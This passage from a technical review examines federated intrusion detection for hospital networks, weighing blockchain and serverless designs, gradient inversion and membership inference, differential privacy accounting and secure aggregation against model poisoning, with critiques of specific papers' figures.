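Public blockchains also charge fees. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum but $0.14 on Arbitrum, which processes transactions separately and posts summaries to Ethereum. One hundred rounds would cost about $2,800 on Ethereum or $14 on Arbitrum. These estimates depend on fees and exchange rates that change constantly.

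Energy use is harder to assess. FIDChain and SA-FLIDS avoid mining, the energy-intensive competition that some blockchains use to add new blocks, but neither team measured energy use, and Phan and colleagues leave it to future work. *Blockchain for Federated Learning in the Internet of Things* (2025) warns that sending model updates over slow wireless links would increase energy use and delays. The extra energy use matters more for battery-powered wearables than for a hospital's gateway, which normally has mains power.

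A federation may not need a blockchain. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the same authority could issue ordinary digital certificates, like those websites use, and the server could admit only their holders. This would exclude fake hospitals just as well, with almost no overhead. Unlike with a blockchain, hospitals would have to trust the server's operator to apply the rule and keep accurate logs. All the deployments in Kuo and colleagues' interviews already had a single trusted coordinator, so certificates would probably be enough for federations like those.

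A blockchain makes more sense if the members don't trust any one operator. After a break-in, they could use its records to find the first suspicious round and return to an earlier model, if they had kept a copy. But they would need a separate proof that the server averaged the accepted updates correctly, because the blockchain can't show this.

### Training without a server

Some designs remove the central server. In gossip learning, each hospital sends its model to several neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. This leaves no central machine to fail or be compromised, but each hospital has to judge its neighbours by itself. In a ring, where each hospital has two neighbours, a single attacker supplies half of what each adjacent hospital receives.

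Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, show how a malicious neighbour can take over. Suppose a hospital has a value of 1.0 for one parameter, two honest neighbours send 0.9 and 1.1, and the attacker wants the average to be 0.4. With equal weights, the attacker sends

4 × 0.4 − (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1) = −1.4

This is like model replacement, but the attacker has two advantages. The attacker in the study sees the honest models before sending the false one, so the result is exact. They can also send a different value to each neighbour, whereas a server gives every participant the same average.

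The team tested this on handwritten digits with eight honest participants and one attacker. Each honest participant limited how much any neighbour could change its model in one round, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing, from 83.9% or 87.0%, depending on how the participants set the limit. A second attack isolated a single victim, whose accuracy fell to 15.4% or 9.2%, while the others kept 62.1% or 49.4%.

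Raynal and colleagues conclude that learning between peers can never be more robust than learning through a server. They assume that the attacker can read every message in the network, which is a strong assumption but would hold if all hospitals sent their models to each other. They also assume that the server is honest. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) finds a similar problem with privacy, because a malicious peer can gain the same ability as a curious server to spy on others' updates.

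A test on network traffic seems to suggest the opposite. In *Analysis of privacy-preserving federated learning's resilience against adverse attacks*, Molose, Isong and colleagues (2025) compared five training methods on NSL-KDD, an old general dataset. FedAvg with several layers of servers was the most accurate without an attack, at 93.57%, but lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers poisoned the data. A gossip method with random exchanges held up best, at 83.31%.

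The two results are compatible because poisoning data is a much weaker attack than calculating a separate false model for each neighbour. A serverless federation may therefore cope well with a hospital whose records are corrupt but still fail against an intruder who controls that hospital's training software.

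## Do privacy protections help or hinder the defence?

Privacy protections can both help and hinder the defence. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the detector about a single record, but it makes rare attacks harder to detect. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, which protects privacy but also stops the server from spotting a poisoned update.

### What an update gives away

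Gradient inversion reconstructs training records from an update. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, start from a simple case, in which a model trains on one record. A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies each column of the record by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. The gradient for each weight is then the value in that column times some factor, and the gradient for the bias is the factor itself. Dividing the first by the second gives back the record. For the SYN flood from the first section and a factor of 0.01:

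| | Packets per second | Share with SYN flag | Share with ACK flag | Average packet size | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 198 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Divided by the bias gradient | 19,800 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 54 | |

(Real detectors rescale the columns first, so the server would recover rescaled values.)

If the model trains on many records at once, the division produces only a blend of them. A dishonest server can separate them by choosing the parameters it sends out. Diana and colleagues give many neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron responds only to records whose weighted sum exceeds its threshold. If one neuron responds above 10 and the next above 20, the difference between their gradients, after rescaling, comes only from records with sums between 10 and 20. If only one record falls in that range, the server can recover it exactly. If several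 do, the server divides the range more finely in the next round.

This attack recovered all 2,048 records of a participant's income data in 11 rounds, and a built-in test showed which reconstructions were correct. However, the participant computed each update in a single step on its whole dataset and never checked the model it received. A hospital that tested each new model on its own traffic might notice that the model detected intrusions poorly.

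A server that only observes has to reconstruct records by trial and error. It invents records, computes the update they would cause and adjusts them until that update resembles the real one. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *TabLeak*, repeated this from many starting points and trusted the values on which the attempts agreed. They recovered 70.8% to 84.9% of the data from batches of 32 records. With batches of 128, they could still extract a quarter of the data with more than 90% accuracy. The attacker may not need to know the exact batch size. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) found that a moderate overestimate generally did not harm its attack.

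Other research suggests that servers that only observe pose less of a risk. *ARES* (2026) notes that larger batches make this kind of reconstruction less accurate, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that such reconstruction is improbable for images in modern systems. This conclusion may not apply to traffic records, which have far fewer values than images. But a hospital that makes several passes through hundreds of thousands of records sends an update that mixes them all, so an observing server would probably recover much less than Vero and colleagues did.

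A reconstructed network flow reveals less than a reconstructed X-ray, but it can still expose a hospital's equipment or a patient's illness. The flow's label could be just as sensitive, because a record marked "spoofing" suggests that the hospital has suffered an attack it may not have disclosed.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they have trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was included. Someone who had recorded traffic from a patient's glucose sensor could use this to test whether a particular hospital had treated the patient. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an attack on a FedAvg detector was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

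### Hiding each record in noise

Differential privacy puts a limit on such inferences. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If δ is negligible and an attacker starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data, the result can raise that certainty to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This maximum is 73% for an ε of 1 and 95% for an ε of 3, so a value of 3 is not especially strict.

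Al-Sharo and colleagues use the standard method, DP-SGD, which changes every training step in two ways. It first shortens the gradient of each record to a maximum length C, as norm clipping does with whole updates. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The method then adds up the shortened gradients ĝᵢ of a batch B, adds random noise and divides by the number of records:

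g̃ = (1 / |B|) × (sum of all ĝᵢ + N(0, σ²C²))

where N(0, σ²C²) is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC, drawn separately for each parameter. For a nominal ε of 3 on CICIoMT2024, the team set σ to 0.72, with 1,024 records per batch. The noise in each parameter then has a standard deviation of 0.72 / 1,024 = 0.0007, and a single record can shift the average by at most 1 / 1,024 = 0.001.

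This hides individual records, but it also hides rare attacks. If a batch contains 500 flood records, together they can shift the average by up to 0.49, far more than the noise. Two spoofing records can shift it by no more than 0.002. The results fit this explanation:

| Stated ε | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.52% | 97.89% |
| 8 | 99.24% | 97.51% |
| 5 | 98.91% | 96.98% |
| 3 | 98.18% | 95.73% |
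| 1 | 96.21% | 92.81% |

At an ε of 1, the detector made about eight times as many errors as without noise. Macro-F1 fell by 5.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.3, which suggests that detection of the rarer classes worsened most. The Gotham results are less consistent, since macro-F1 rose from 95.38% without noise to 96.40% at an ε of 8, although accuracy fell.

Al-Sharo and colleagues also tried an early gradient inversion attack from 2019. Its mean squared error was 0.171 without noise and 0.851 at a stated ε of 3. Since the columns were standardised, guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1, so the noise made the attack little better than guessing. They say newer attacks might do better. They also attribute the detector's resistance without noise to its small number of parameters, although that number is in doubt.

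### Is the stated epsilon right?

Every training step that uses a record can reveal a little more about it. To calculate ε, one therefore needs the number of steps and the share of records in each batch, as well as the noise. Al-Sharo and colleagues appear to have both of these wrong:

| | Paper's calculation | Average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records per batch | 1,024 / 3,204,537 = 0.00032 | 1,024 / 256,363 = 0.0040 |
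| Steps | 50 rounds × 5 passes = 250 | 250 per pass × 5 passes × 30 rounds = 37,500 |

The paper counts each pass through the data as one step, but a pass takes an average participant about 250 steps. It also treats each batch as a sample from the entire dataset, when a participant draws only from its own tenth of the training data. (The 30 rounds reflect the selection of six out of ten participants in each of 50 rounds.)

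If training ran for all 50 rounds, the corrected figures and the same accounting method give an ε of about 10 for the noise with a stated ε of 3, and about 2.3 for the noise with a stated ε of 1. The paper's own inputs would give an ε of about 1.2 instead of 3. The accuracy figures may still be right for the noise the team added, but that noise provides much weaker privacy than the stated ε values imply.

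Small hospitals have the least privacy protection. A hospital with a tenth of the average number of records takes a tenth as many training steps, but each batch contains ten times as large a share of its data. The larger share raises ε more than the fewer steps lower it, so the hospital's ε is higher.

The guarantee also covers each flow, not each patient. A bedside monitor may produce thousands of flows during a patient's stay, and each additional flow weakens the limit on what an attacker can learn about the patient.

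In *FedSMOTE-DP*, Alsolami and Ilyas (2026) report that privacy protection need not reduce accuracy. They tested a federated detector on CICIoMT2024 and WUSTL-EHMS-2020. Its accuracy was 93.20% without privacy noise or any correction for rare classes, 94.50% with noise at ε = 3, and 94.60% when each participant also used SMOTE, which creates artificial records of rare attacks by blending real ones.

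Noise can improve a model by preventing it from memorising its training data. But the paper describes unstable validation results during training, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points may be partly due to chance. SMOTE also complicates the privacy guarantee, because one real record can influence several artificial ones. Limiting each training record's gradient therefore no longer limits the real record's total influence. Unless the accounting allows for this, the true ε will be higher than the stated one.

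### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation protects the updates on their way to the average. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The masks here are 5 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 8 for B and C:

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
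|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | + 5 + 3 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.2 | − 5 + 8 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.5 | − 3 − 8 | −10.5 |
| **Sum** | **0.6** | **0** | **0.6** |

The server can recover the sum of the updates but none of the individual values. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before adding the masks.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server is left with 7.9 + 3.2 = 11.1 instead of 0.1. To prevent this, the hospitals distribute pieces of the secrets that generate their masks in advance, and the missing masks can be reconstructed from enough of these pieces. Al-Sharo and colleagues propose requiring at least six pieces for ten hospitals. Only six hospitals take part in each round, so if only those six hold pieces, a single dropout would make recovery impossible.

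Masking takes little time. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues measured it at 0.12 seconds per round on a Raspberry Pi 4. Al-Sharo and colleagues report 1.2 seconds per round for their system, with data traffic rising from 6.2 to 15.6 megabytes.

Masks don't protect against every server. *ARES* describes an earlier attack, LOKI, in which a dishonest server sends each participant a differently configured model so that it can tell their contributions apart even in the sum. Participants could guard against this by comparing the models they receive. Secure aggregation also doesn't limit what the finished detector reveals, which is the problem differential privacy addresses.

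### The server can't filter what it can't see

In the earlier example with five hospitals, four sent updates close to 1 and an attacker sent −11. With secure aggregation, the server can access only the sum, about −7. That total may be a sign that something is wrong, but the server can't use it to calculate a median or identify which hospital to exclude.

Al-Sharo and colleagues list both secure aggregation and a similarity filter among their defences. The filter compares each participant's update with the median, so the server has to see every update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. They write that secure aggregation "can be integrated", but they don't explain how the filter would then work. As described, the design doesn't give a hospital both the reported protection against poisoning and protection against a server that tries to infer private data from individual updates.

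Differential privacy causes a milder conflict with the same filter. Suppose an honest update consists of a useful part of length 1 and random noise of length s. In a model with many parameters, the noise is almost at right angles to the useful part, so the update's similarity to the true direction is about

1 / √(1 + s²)

At s = 0.75 this is exactly 0.8, the filter's minimum. With more noise, the server would start to reject honest hospitals. The exact limit would differ because the median also contains some noise. The team reports its results with noise separately from its results under attack, so neither set shows whether this happens.

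AL-Mashakbah and colleagues take the conflict more seriously. TW-Fed, their trust-scoring system, masks the full updates but not the short sketches it uses for scoring. Each number in a sketch is a random combination of all the parameters, and together these numbers preserve enough of the updates' directions for the server to compare them.

That is only a partial solution, because the sketch reveals some of what the mask hides. Its 1,024 numbers are far fewer than the model's parameters, but still far more than the 46 columns in a traffic record. As in ordinary gradient inversion, a server could invent records, compute their sketch and adjust them until it matches the one it received. This might not work, because the update mixes so many records. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues didn't test it, but they acknowledge that sketches offer no cryptographic guarantee and suggest adding noise to them.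 The poisoning defence also still has the gap described earlier, because a client can send a sketch that doesn't match its masked update.

### Other ways to have both

One option is to use secure aggregation within small groups and filter the group sums. For example, ten hospitals could form five pairs, and the server could take the median of the five sums. The median can tolerate one attacker, who would spoil only one sum. But three attackers would land in three different pairs two-thirds of the time and control a majority of the sums, whereas a median of ten individual updates tolerates four attackers. Larger groups hide each hospital better but leave the server fewer sums to compare.

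The server could also filter the updates while they are encrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but the simpler kinds allow only addition. That is enough to compute an average, but a median or a similarity score needs more elaborate methods. Soomro and colleagues describe two such systems: ShieldFL, which compares encrypted updates by direction, and SafeFL, in which several parties jointly compute the result without seeing the inputs. They criticise SafeFL for the large amount of computation it needs.

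Even encryption that supports only addition can be slow. Soomro and colleagues measured 0.098 seconds to encrypt one number with a 2,048-bit key. At that speed, encrypting TW-Fed's 119,812 parameters one by one would take more than three hours per round. Packing several parameters into one encrypted number, or sending fewer parameters, would shorten this, but masking takes only a fraction of a second.

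A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a hospital show that its hidden update satisfies a rule without revealing anything else about it. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cover such proofs in their survey. A rule capping the update's length would stop an attacker from replacing the shared model with one hugely exaggerated update. It wouldn't stop label flipping, which can produce updates of normal length. Hospitals would also need extra computing time to create the proofs.

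Trusted hardware could avoid most of this work. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The server could decrypt the updates there, filter them with any rule and release only the average. The hospitals would need a server with a suitable chip and would need to trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip could expose every update. According to Soomro and colleagues, an existing system, TrustFL, depends on such hardware.

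### SecureDyn-FL and its auditor

Soomro and colleagues propose a trusted auditor as a solution. Participants encrypt their updates, and the auditor groups similar ones, measures how far each is from its group and compares this distance with the previous round's. It then accepts, downgrades or rejects each update, and the server combines those that were not rejected.

The paper doesn't make clear how the auditor measures distances without reading the updates. It describes in detail a version of ElGamal encryption that supports only addition, but measuring distances also requires multiplication. Another passage mentions CKKS, a scheme that does allow multiplication. The auditor issues the participants' keys, so it might be able to decrypt their updates, but the paper says the auditor learns nothing about them.

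The team tested the system on N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from nine consumer devices infected with malware. The data were very uneven, with an alpha of 0.1, and there were 20 participants. The accuracies were:

| Attack | FedAvg | ShieldFL | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04% | 97.32% | 97.42% |
| Benign traffic labelled as attacks | 97.41% | 46.95% | 96.71% |
| Attacks labelled as benign | 91.52% | 93.31% | 97.21% |
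| Both | 81.85% | 96.13% | 96.02% |
| Scaled updates | 45.12% | 45.20% | 97.07% |

SecureDyn-FL was the only one of the three to remain accurate in every test. The text also describes it as the most accurate without an attack, at 98.42%, but the table contradicts this. The 99.01% in the abstract comes from a second test, under an attack in which the malicious participants all sent the same model. This figure is also odd, because SecureDyn-FL was less accurate in that test without an attack, at 98.40%.

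Encryption reduced the success rate of membership inference from 82% to 51%, about the same as guessing. This is expected for a server that sees only encrypted updates. The result doesn't show what the auditor or a participant who receives the decrypted model could learn. The study also excluded colluding participants, a dishonest auditor and sophisticated adaptive attacks, although according to the abstract the system detects "stealthy and adaptive poisoning attacks".

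If hospitals have to trust an auditor anyway, they could instead trust the server's operator to receive the updates over encrypted connections, filter them and delete them. An intruder on the server could then read the updates, but removing addresses and exact times from the training data would limit what the updates reveal. For a small group of hospitals that know each other, this seems more practical than filtering the updates while they are encrypted, but it is much less suitable for hospitals that don't.

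### Do clipping and noise also stop poisoning?

Privacy protections help the defence a little, depending on who applies them. In DP-SGD, each hospital limits the size of its own gradients and adds its own noise, but an intruder who controls the training software can skip both steps.

The method is more useful against a compromised device behind an honest gateway. Poisoned flows often have large gradients because they contradict what the model has learned, and the limit on gradient length removes this advantage. Ten poisoned records in a batch of 1,024 can shift the average gradient by at most 10 / 1,024, or about 1%, of the maximum length. But records of a new attack also have large gradients, so the detector learns more slowly from them too.

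Differential privacy's formal guarantee adds little protection against poisoning. The factor e^ε applies to a single record. For ten records it becomes e^(10ε), which is about 10 trillion at an ε of 3, so it sets no meaningful limit on what ten poisoned flows can do. The limit is even weaker for a device that sends thousands of them.

If a server has access to the individual updates, it can clip them and add noise itself. Clipping prevents one hospital from replacing the model in a single round, but in the earlier test of the backdoor attack on DÏoT, clipping and noise together caused false alarms without stopping the attack.

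Noise can help an attacker who hides small shifts within the spread of honest updates. In *A Little Is Enough*, the size of the shift is proportional to that spread, so if noise doubles the spread, the shift can be twice as large. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues write that differential privacy doesn't directly prevent poisoning, and that noise can make classes harder to tell apart when some are rare. A hospital federation has good reason to cap the length of updates even if it adds no noise. Adding noise makes sense only if the privacy is worth the attacks that the detector will miss.
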